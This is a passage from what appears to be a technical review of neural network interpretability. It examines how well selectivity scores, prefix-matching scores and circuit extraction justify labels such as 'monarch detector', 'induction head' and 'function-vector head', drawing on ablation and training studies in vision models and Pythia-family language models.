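Across all units, precision and the index had a correlation of 0.38. Both were nearly unrelated to maximum informedness (correlations of 0.15 and 0.14). Maximum informedness is the largest difference, over all classes and cutoffs, between the share of a class's images that pass the cutoff and the share of other images that pass it.

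### The monarch butterfly unit

Unit fc6.1199 scores high on all of these measures. Its precision is 0.98 because 59 of its top 60 images show monarch butterflies, its index is 0.92, and its maximum informedness is 0.82. It counts as a monarch butterfly detector under the 75% rule.

But the dataset contains 1,241 monarchs, so a cutoff at the top 60 images misses 95% of them. The unit's responses to monarchs cover its whole range, and 72 of the monarch images don't activate it at all. Top-60 precision doesn't capture this variation because it is calculated without the lower-ranked images.

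With a lower cutoff, more monarch images pass, but so do more images of other things. Gale and colleagues report that at the cutoff with the highest informedness, over 99% of the images that pass are not monarchs. They call this the false-alarm rate, but their methods section defines that term as the share of non-monarch images that pass, which is much lower.

The published numbers limit how many monarch images and how many other images can pass. Because 72 of the 1,241 monarch images produce no response, at most 1,169 can pass, a hit rate of 94.2%. Informedness, here 82%, is the hit rate minus the share of other images that pass, so that share is at most 94.2% − 82% = 12.2%, or about 87,900 of the 720,295 other images.

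| Cutoff | Monarchs that pass | Other images that pass | Hit rate | Share of other images that pass | Share of passing images that are not monarchs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.0001% | 1.7% |
| Highest informedness (upper limits) | 1,169 | about 87,900 | 94.2% | 12.2% | 98.7% |

The figure of over 99% is slightly higher than the unit's other scores allow, but it mostly reflects how rare monarchs are, at about 1 image in 580. If half of the images were monarchs, the unit would, at the same cutoff, pass 94% of the monarchs and 12% of the other images, and only about 11% of the passing images would be false alarms. In the real dataset, a cutoff with this hit rate would have to reject 99.84% of the other images for half of the passing images to be monarchs.

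The 99% figure matters to someone who wants to find monarchs in this collection, or to flag any rare behaviour with a labelled component, because they have to deal with the false alarms whatever their cause. The 12% figure is a better measure of what the unit responds to, since it would stay the same if someone added more monarchs to the dataset.

Gale and colleagues also used a score that allows no false alarms: the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than every image outside the class. The highest score in the network was 8%, for unit fc7.255 on monarch butterflies. This test seems too harsh, because one odd or mislabelled photograph among 720,000 can greatly lower a unit's score. ImageNet also has other butterfly categories, so a unit that responded to butterflies in general would fail as a monarch detector.

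They accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable requires some cutoff that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The butterfly unit fails this standard at both cutoffs in the table if the values in the second row are near their upper limits. They more modestly describe the unit as responding to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things.

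### Buses and airplanes

Gale and colleagues then tested 49 units from three newer networks. The units already had the label "bus" in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the original work. The test used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus categories. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but no unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. One unit with an overlap of 0.11 had no buses among its top 100.

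This is good evidence that the overlap score doesn't predict precision, but some of the units are better detectors than their precision suggests. A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so a unit with 50 is far from random. Each photograph also has only one category, so if a bus unit responds to a bus in the background of a "traffic light" photograph, the response counts as an error even though it is correct.

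The butterfly unit is fairly similar to a unit that supporters of Network Dissection present as a success. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found an "airplane" unit with an overlap of 0.09 in a network trained on places. On ImageNet, a simple cutoff on this unit separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of other images that the cutoff rejects, so the unit's informedness is 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.71, compared with 0.82 for the butterfly unit.

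One group reports a unit that scores 0.71 as a detector, while the other reports a unit that scores 0.82 as evidence that there are no detectors. If the airplane unit accepts 85.6% of airplane images and rejects 85.6% of all others, and airplanes are 2 of 1,000 equally common categories, then almost 99% of the images above its cutoff would not be airplanes. The two groups disagree more about how well a unit must perform to be called a detector than about how the units behave.

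### Does removing a selective unit matter?

A selective unit might still be unimportant to the network. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablating units one at a time in three networks. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. However, they measured selectivity only for the output classes and warned that the result might not extend to features such as wheels or fur.

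Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it barely shows in the overall score. For over half of the units in the layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy by more than 10 points in at least one class.

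With 365 classes and only 200 test images per class, some large drops in the worst-affected class will occur by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random directions in the layer's activations for comparison. This damaged individual classes less than removing real units did, so the concentrated damage is not just due to chance. In this analysis, more selective units also tended to cause larger drops in their worst-affected class.

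The evidence that the damage falls on the class in the label is weaker. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's index for every class, which class would suffer most when they removed the unit. On two networks not used in training, it was right 38% of the time. Guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so the index is very informative, but the prediction is still wrong for most units. Overlap scores did about as well, at 39%. Some of the wrong predictions are probably close, such as "hotel room" for "bedroom", but this count treats all errors alike.

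Removing units in groups gives clearer evidence. In the same network as the airplane unit, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only those 20 units left, it was still 77.7%. Results were similar for the other 364 classes.

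The network seems to recognise a ski resort from several things that also appear in other places, and none of those four units is a ski resort detector. This helps explain why the class-conditional index is a poor guide to importance. A snow unit responds to several classes, so its index is low for each. The units that mattered to many classes also had the highest overlap with a concept, which supports labels such as "snow" more than labels taken from the network's output classes. However, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by their importance, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have been found from their labels alone.

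*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a related pattern in newer networks. At most layers, certain neurons are much more likely to be influential for images of one class, and similar classes rely on similar sets of neurons.

### Training with more or less selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that it had learned to use. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. For that, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training. They used the loss

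cross-entropy − α × (mean class-conditional index),

where cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong answers. A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting.

In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. For a unit with the average index, the response to its preferred class fell from about 2.1 to about 1.6 times the response to other classes. Accuracy was still no worse than normal when the mean index had fallen to 0.12. In a smaller network trained on another dataset, penalizing selectivity could reduce the index by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong reward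 reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

The penalty might move selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity index and found that these became less selective too. But in the last two convolutional layers, the most selective combinations were almost as selective as before. Researchers find most object detectors in those layers, so there the penalty may have hidden the selectivity more than it removed it.

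The experiment shows that a network can classify images well without many class-selective units. This is compatible with the ablation results, because an ordinary network may depend on units that a differently trained network can do without. The experiment also provides little evidence about snow and bed units, because they respond to several classes and the penalty would affect them less.

### What newer scores add

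Later work has tried to avoid a fixed list of classes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a neuron by how similar its most activating images are to one another. To check the score against human judgement, people compared the top images of two neurons in each of 1,000 questions. Their answers matched the scores 55.7% of the time when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, which is close to chance, and 93.5% of the time when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. A cutoff on this score would therefore also do little to distinguish neurons just above it from those just below.

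Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, look for polysemantic units. They cluster the 50 image patches that activate a unit most, and multiply three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how well they match image classes, and how clearly each one fits a written concept. They sensibly compare each score with a null distribution, but the null for the first score can't work because it rotates all the patches together in the space where the distances are measured. This leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters in the null data are exactly as well separated as the real ones. The other two nulls shuffle cluster labels or text, which does break the link being tested. Their finding that later layers have more polysemantic units therefore rests on only two calibrated scores.

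A score for single units can also miss a change in how units work together. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged units on a grid and trained image transformers with a penalty for differences between neighbours. They patched the activations of the 16 units that a class activated most into a run on an image of another class. In ordinary networks, this affected the output 1.68 times as much as patching 16 random units, and in networks trained with the strongest penalty, 2.79 times as much. The average selectivity of single neurons hardly changed (0.234 and 0.236). The study used only three seeds per setting, and a test that treats each seed as one observation is not significant (p = 0.08), although the ratio was above 2.5 for all three seeds with the strongest penalty.

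### Selectivity in larger networks

AlexNet is much smaller than current models, so its units may be a poor guide to theirs. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They ran pairs of independently trained models on the same inputs and looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which are neurons in the two models that are each other's closest match, judged by the correlation of their activations.

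The number of matched neurons grew roughly as N^0.5 to N^0.7, where N is the total number of neurons. A model with ten times as many neurons would have about three to five times as many matched ones, so the matched share would fall by half or more. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest did not. For vision models, Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared a single visual feature. As model size increased, the share of neurons that passed this test rose among matched neurons and fell among the others. For language models, they measured whether a neuron's output weights favoured a small set of tokens. Average selectivity across a model could therefore stay flat or fall even as some neurons became easier to label.

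They explain the split as the result of features competing for neurons. A model has more features to represent than neurons, and works best when the important features each have a neuron largely to themselves. If the importance of the feature with rank r falls as r^(−β), the number of features that have a neuron largely to themselves grows as N^(1/β). Values of β between about 1.4 and 2 would give the exponents they measured. The remaining features share neurons in ways that differ between models, which makes those neurons harder to match and to name.

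The vision test has the same weakness as top-60 precision, since a neuron's top 20 images don't show which images it misses. Dravid and colleagues treat both measures as indirect evidence. They also tested one matched neuron, from a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on a complete dataset. The neuron seemed to respond to JavaScript code. They ranked functions in a collection of code by the neuron's activation and kept the top ones, up to the amount of JavaScript in the collection. This selection had an F1 of 0.98, where F1 = 2PH/(P + H) combines precision P and hit rate H. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06.

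The butterfly unit's F1 at its top-60 cutoff is also 0.09, because its hit rate is so low. The JavaScript neuron's task was easier in some ways, because JavaScript made up around 6% of the collection, far more than the monarchs' share of ImageNet, and a function contains many tokens for a neuron to respond to. The researchers also picked this single example for its selectivity. Still, its hit rate and precision are both high, and none of the hidden units that Gale and colleagues analysed in AlexNet came close to that combination.

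## Induction heads in language models

Units in image classifiers are labeled by what activates them, whereas attention heads are more often labeled by where they attend. The best-known label of this kind is "induction head". If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head attends from the second "Harry" back to "Potter" and makes "Potter" more likely as the next word. More generally, after A B … A, it attends to B and predicts that B comes next. Many researchers think these heads produce in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

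### How two heads can copy a pattern

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described how very small transformers made only of attention layers continue the pattern "A B … A" with B. One head can't easily do this alone, because nothing about B shows that it followed A. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at B then carries the information that A came just before. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches this information, so the head attends to B and copies B's identity into the prediction.

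This is the simplest way to produce the behaviour, but there are others. A head could match the last two or three tokens instead of one, which would help if A had appeared several times with different successors. A model that tracks positions could also find the first A and move one place to the right.

### A score for the attention pattern

To look for induction heads in a larger model, researchers give it a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Knowledge of English doesn't help to predict random tokens, so the only useful clue in the second copy is the first copy. If the sequence has N tokens, a head's prefix-matching score is

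(1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1,

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use this version with N = 1,000. With N = 5, the model reads A B C D E A B C D E, and the sum has four terms. The weights here are made up:

| Position i | Token there | Token to attend to | Its position | Attention weight |
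|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | 2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | B | C | 3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | C | D | 4 | 0.9 |
| 9 | D | E | 5 | 0.6 |

The weights add up to 3.0, so the score is 3.0/4 = 0.75. A head that attended equally to every token up to the current one would score 0.14 on this sequence, but only about 0.0007 with N = 1,000. The same score is therefore much more impressive on a long sequence.

Published scores may not be comparable even when papers give the same formula. Bajaj and colleagues report an average over all heads of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, with most heads in a model scoring about the same. Under the formula, a typical Mistral head would have to give over half of its attention to one token among more than a thousand. That seems very unlikely, so they probably calculated the scores in some other way. Their ranking of heads could still be useful, but a cutoff based on their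 scores would not be reliable in another study.

### One name with three meanings

"Induction head" can mean a head that shows the attention pattern, a head that works by the two-head mechanism, or a head that a model needs for learning from examples in its prompt. The prefix-matching score measures only the attention pattern, and only on random tokens.

The score also leaves out what the head writes, because it uses the attention weights but not the values. A head could attend to B and write something that has little to do with B or even makes B less likely. Language models do contain heads that suppress copying. In the name-completion task from the first section, some of GPT-2's high-scoring heads affect the answer mainly through heads in later layers, which read their output and copy the name.

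A high score doesn't establish the mechanism either. In *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025), a line from Shakespeare's *Richard III* appears seven times in a row, so a token can have several earlier copies. Of four induction heads in the same layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first and one to all of them about equally. The fourth also attended to all the repetitions, but included the tokens around the expected one. The usual test can't reveal such differences because each token in it has only one earlier copy.

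Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the line in three ways and mixed the three versions, so that the same word had a different successor in each. After a few repetitions, one head attended only to successors from the matching version. The simple mechanism can't do this, because a record of one preceding token is the same in all three versions. The head must have received information about a longer stretch of text. Saanum and Schulz looked only at attention patterns, so their results don't show how much these differences affect the model's predictions.

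There is better evidence for the two-head mechanism from groups of heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tested three models, each with about a billion active parameters, on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had a pair A B somewhere in the middle and A again at the end. Pythia 1B ranked B first in 4.05% of the sequences. When Xu removed its eight strongest previous-token heads, the rate fell to zero, as the mechanism predicts. The rates for the other two models fell from 1.00% to zero and from 4.80% to 0.30%. The comparison with random heads is less convincing. Xu lists the same control results here as for the removal of three or four induction heads, so the random heads probably didn't match the previous-token heads in number or layer.

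### A head with several jobs

Tests on random tokens can also miss what a head does in ordinary text. When a sentence is followed by its translation, some high-scoring heads attend to the matching word, even where the word order differs. In random tokens, simple repetition may be the only pattern such a head can use. Conversely, GPT-2 small has heads with low prefix-matching scores whose contribution depends heavily on distant context.

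In 2023, researchers studied one head in the second layer of a four-layer attention-only model. In an earlier task, the head had acted as an induction head in one part of the prompt and a previous-token head in another. They collected about 5 million of its attention patterns, one for each token in 5,000 samples of web text and code, and classified a pattern if simple behaviours accounted for at least 95% of it.

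The most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens. The second was inactivity, in which the head attends to the markers at the start or end of a text, and the third was patterns the researchers couldn't classify. Induction appeared only in the smallest of the four classes, combined with previous-token attention. After some line breaks in code, the researchers couldn't classify about 87% of the patterns. Many of these seemed to be attention to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

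The researchers then wrote prompts that called for one behaviour at a time and, at the critical token, forced the head to attend only to the start marker.

| Behaviour | Correct top prediction, intact | With the head's attention blocked | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Previous tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

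The model clearly uses all three behaviours. The label "induction head" would be correct for the first set of prompts but misleading for most of the text this component processes. However, the prompts were chosen to bring out each behaviour, so the table doesn't show how much each one contributes to ordinary text. The model is also tiny, and heads in a larger model may be more specialised.

### Different cutoffs, different lists

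Most heads with some tendency towards induction don't get the label, and the number that do depends on the selection rule. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) labels the top 2% of all heads in a model. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) labels the top 2% within each layer, with a minimum of one. The models in the second paper have at most 24 heads per layer, so the minimum always applies, and the rule selects one head from every layer even if none there does induction. In the largest of these models trained only on natural text, 12 of the 30 selected heads had a positive induction score.

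Xu divides a head's attention to B by its attention to a typical other token to get a selectivity ratio, and counts the head as part of the induction circuit if the ratio is at least 50. On sequences of 256 tokens, a ratio of 50 means that the head gives B roughly 16–20% of its attention, depending on how the baseline is calculated. Xu also builds a null distribution by calculating this ratio for randomly chosen target positions.

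| Rule | Model | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2% of all heads (Yin and Steinhardt) | Pythia 6.9B | about 20 of 1,024 |
| Top head of each layer (Sabry and Belz) | Their 1B model | 30 of 720 |
| Ratio of at least 50 (Xu) | Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 |
| Above the 99th percentile of the null (Xu) | Pythia 1B | 33 of 128 |

A weak preference for B is common, and most of it is real, since about one head in Pythia 1B should pass the last test by chance. The ratio of 50 selects only the heads with the most extreme preference. A fixed ratio at least allows a model to have no induction heads, while a rule based on rank always finds some.

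Xu checked the cutoff by removing all the heads above each of several values. In OLMoE, a model that activates only part of its network for each token, cutoffs of 30 and 50 select the same four heads, and removing them reduces accuracy to zero. In OLMo 1B, removing just two heads, both with ratios above 100, has almost the same effect. Pythia 1B has no clear gap in the ratios. Its accuracy is 0.25% without the three heads above 50, 0.05% without the six above 30, and zero without the eleven above 10. The label therefore separates heads fairly cleanly in OLMoE and OLMo 1B, but in Pythia 1B the boundary is mostly Xu's choice.

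Some heads pass more than one test. In Pythia 410M, one head has a ratio of 287 for the first token of the text and 124 for induction. If each head got only one label, this one would be called a "first-token head", yet removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on induction.

### Function-vector heads

Function vectors are an alternative to induction heads as an explanation for in-context learning. Given the prompt "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", the model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. It can't copy the answer from an earlier example because "good" hasn't appeared before. Certain heads seem to write a summary of the task, called a function vector. When researchers add this vector to the activations for a prompt that contains only "good:", a model may answer "bad".

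To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's function-vector score is

f(shuffled prompt, with the head replaced) − f(shuffled prompt),

where f is the model's output for the correct answer. A head scores high if its output alone helps the model to recover the task. Unlike the prefix-matching score, this one measures the effect of what the head writes.

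"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" calculated an induction score and a function-vector score for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of heads on one score did not overlap with the top 2% on the other, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

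Both results depend on the same cutoff, the top 2% of heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, that includes only the first 20. A typical function-vector head is in the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, roughly ranks 50 to 100, so it is not on the induction list but would be if the list included the top 10%. The lists for small models are also too short to measure overlap precisely. A model with 144 heads has two or three heads per list, and even with 20 per list, an overlap of 5% is a single head.

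Yin and Steinhardt next removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads, especially in larger models. They then spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did only about as much damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. Earlier studies that credited induction heads with learning from examples may have been measuring heads that were also function-vector heads.

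Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads by their effect on tasks with examples, then tested them on separate tasks of the same kind. They chose induction heads by their attention to random tokens, so the function-vector heads were very likely to do better. The comparison is still useful because many researchers had taken a high prefix-matching score as a sign that a head is important on such tasks.

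Researchers disagree partly because they use "in-context learning" in two senses. Some measure it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two measures track different abilities, so a head can matter for only one of them.

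A head's label can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change. They suspect that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads might still do induction along with other jobs, and score lower because their attention is divided, much like the head with several jobs in the four-layer model. Removing function-vector heads that had no significant induction score still hurt performance, which they count as evidence against this second explanation.

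### Training a model to score higher

If the score measured something that models need for learning from examples, raising it should help them learn from examples. Sabry and Belz tested this by adding copying exercises to the training data of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string, the reversed string, or either one at random. The exercises were frequent at the start of training and gradually disappeared. All models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation.

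In the two smaller model sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier than in models trained only on natural text, and there were slightly more of them. This made little difference to performance on tasks with examples. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with exercises scored 23.9, and the one trained without them scored 23.6.

The results for the largest models fit the paper's title less well. Among these, the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks in induction score, and 12 of its heads had a positive score, against 6 in the best model trained with exercises. It also did clearly better on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list. Since a higher score went with better learning in the largest models, the case against the score rests mainly on the smaller ones. But even in those, the exercises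 replaced some natural text and made the models worse at predicting ordinary language, which could have cancelled a benefit from stronger induction.

The ablation results are better evidence that a head's score does not always reflect its role. At the smallest model size, removing the top induction heads lowered performance on the simple tasks by 22.6% in the model trained on natural text, but by only 4.9% in the one trained on forward copying, even though the exercises had strengthened induction at that size. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created spare induction heads, so that no small group was essential. These percentages are noisy, since removing random heads from the model trained on natural text improved its performance by 17%.

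Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed natural training data instead and reached a more favourable conclusion. They estimated which training samples most influenced an induction head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. When they repeated up to 10% of the samples, chosen for high influence, induction heads formed sooner. When they blocked learning from such samples, the heads formed later. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads' scores.

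However, Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between late and early tokens, the measure that Yin and Steinhardt found to depend more on induction heads. Chen and colleagues' result doesn't show that the models became better at learning a task from examples. A model trained on repetitive text might also learn to use earlier context without induction heads, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible.

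### Comparing a head with its own average

The prefix-matching score starts from a behaviour that researchers already had in mind. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, instead ask how far a head departs from its own average behaviour. Over a large collection of text, they record how much attention each kind of token gives to each other kind, and the average value vector that the head copies from each kind. For a new text, they combine these averages into a predicted output ẑ and compare it with the real output z. The deviation is

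1 − cos(z, ẑ),

which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. An induction head should deviate a lot, because where it attends depends on what came earlier in this particular text.

To rank the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, they used a version that first averages each head's output over all occurrences of the same token. The 20 heads with the largest deviation fall into three groups by induction score:

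- Three heads score between 0.90 and 0.93.
- Five "name movers", including two backups, score between 0.15 and 0.45.
- The remaining twelve score 0.06 or less, and include heads that copy information about position or the topic of a document.

Some name movers would be mislabeled as induction heads if the cutoff were too low. A cutoff of 0.5 would exclude all five, but three would qualify at 0.3. Xu's ratio of 50 corresponds to an even lower cutoff, although the test sequences differ. The name movers' intermediate scores suggest that they are sensitive to earlier patterns without copying them exactly, and "name mover" already describes their role in one task better than "induction head" does.

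The twelve heads with low induction scores also depend strongly on context, so induction is only one kind of contextual processing. During the training of Pythia-160m, the correlation between deviation and induction score across heads started near zero, peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed, then fell as other contextual heads developed. A list of high-deviation heads would also omit half of the two-head induction mechanism in GPT-2. The previous-token heads that supply the induction heads rank near the bottom for deviation, because their behaviour averages out to ordinary statistics about which words follow which.

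Adler and colleagues also used deviation to select function-vector heads, comparing a head's average output on a task with the output predicted from ordinary text. In Gemma-2-2B, their top ten heads for each task included only two or three of the top ten from the replacement method. Neither list was consistently better. When each method was used to build its own vector, accuracy on past-tense questions was 93% with the deviation method and 47% with the replacement method, but on capital cities it was 1% and 91%. In the larger GPT-J, the lists shared four to seven heads and worked about equally well. Whether a head is labeled a function-vector head therefore depends on the score used, as it does for induction heads.

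### Does the score find heads that matter?

The strongest support for the prefix-matching score comes from removing the heads it selects and comparing the damage with that from removing random heads. Xu did this with the heads above a ratio of 50, taking the random heads from the same layers:

| Model | Heads removed | Intact accuracy | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
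| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In the first two models, removing induction heads did much more damage than removing random heads. In OLMoE, removing random heads did nearly three quarters as much damage, so the effect is less specific to induction heads. The accuracies are also low to begin with (1% is 20 sequences out of 2,000), and results can vary greatly with which random heads are removed. When Xu removed eleven random heads from Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from about 4% to 36%. Eight more random draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%. Some heads apparently work against induction, and a single random draw is a poor control for this model.

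Bajaj and colleagues tested a task on which performance could fall further. Their prompts contained lists of 14 letters, each list followed by a copy, and the model had to copy a new list in order. After recalling one letter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went on to the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores, about 5% of the total, lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability fell from 0.97 to 0 without the induction heads and rose to 1.00 without random ones.

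The contrast is clearer at some ablation sizes than at others. With 100 heads removed from the same Llama model, the values were 0.12 and 0.21, probably because losing that many heads of any kind is harmful. In the version of Llama without instruction tuning, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. The results also varied widely between prompts.

Sabry and Belz found a similar contrast on tasks that need more than copying. Removing the top induction heads from their largest model trained on natural text lowered its performance on the simple tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. But they didn't exclude heads that were also function-vector heads, and the tasks come from the same collection that Yin and Steinhardt used. Those overlapping heads could account for some of the 19.5% drop. Results on copying a list in order are safer evidence,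 because that task requires almost exactly the behaviour that the score measures.

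## Whether labels survive new inputs and retraining

Most studies of induction heads score the heads in one trained copy of a model on one kind of input. If the same procedure would pick different heads on new inputs or after a new training run, the label describes the measurement more than the model. The Pythia models are suited to testing both possibilities because their developers released the training text and, for several of the smaller sizes, nine extra copies trained from different seeds.

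### Seventy-five circuits for one task

A circuit is a part of a network that is enough to do a particular task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it as a set of connections between MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and attention heads. They asked whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words.

Their task is the one induction heads are supposed to do. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in Pythia's training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. For each condition and each of five models, they drew fresh words three times and extracted a circuit each time,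 for a total of 75 circuits.

The extraction method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time. It swaps the signal on a connection for the signal from a run in which random words replace the repeated five, so there is nothing to copy. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC deletes the connection for good. The circuits kept about 31% of the connections in the smallest model and 3% in the largest. In the four larger models, every circuit preserved at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

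To compare two circuits, the researchers divided the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
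| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency affects which connections ACDC keeps, since the gap between the two overlap columns is statistically reliable in every model. But the effect is small compared with the variation within a band. In the 1.4B model, two circuits of equal size would share about 56% of their connections if they came from the same band, and about 54% if they came from different bands. A circuit extracted for rare words would therefore differ greatly from one extracted for common words, but nearly all of that difference would also appear between two circuits from the same band.

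On average, the differences seem to have little effect on accuracy, but there was an exception in the 1.4B model. Its circuits for the two more common bands scored 71.7% on words from the two rarer bands, while the rarer bands' own circuits averaged about 83%. The circuits for rarer words lost no accuracy on the more common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of what the others used. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models the loss was in the opposite direction. So the asymmetry probably doesn't hold for rare words in general.

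### Why different circuits can do the same thing

Suppose connections X and Y carry the same information and either one is enough. ACDC tests X first. Removing X hardly changes the output because Y is still there, so ACDC deletes X. Y is now essential, so it stays. On slightly different inputs, removing X might change the output just enough for ACDC to keep X and delete Y instead. The two circuits look different, but the model has done the same thing both times. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" and warn that a structural difference alone isn't evidence of a different mechanism.

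The test used connections that ACDC had kept for only one of the five bands. In the 1.4B model, adding one band's connections to those common to all five raised accuracy on that band by 76 percentage points and on the others by 73. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. Connections found only for rare words therefore help almost as much with common words, so labeling them "rare-word connections" would be misleading. About 90% of the single-band connections also appeared in only one of the three draws.

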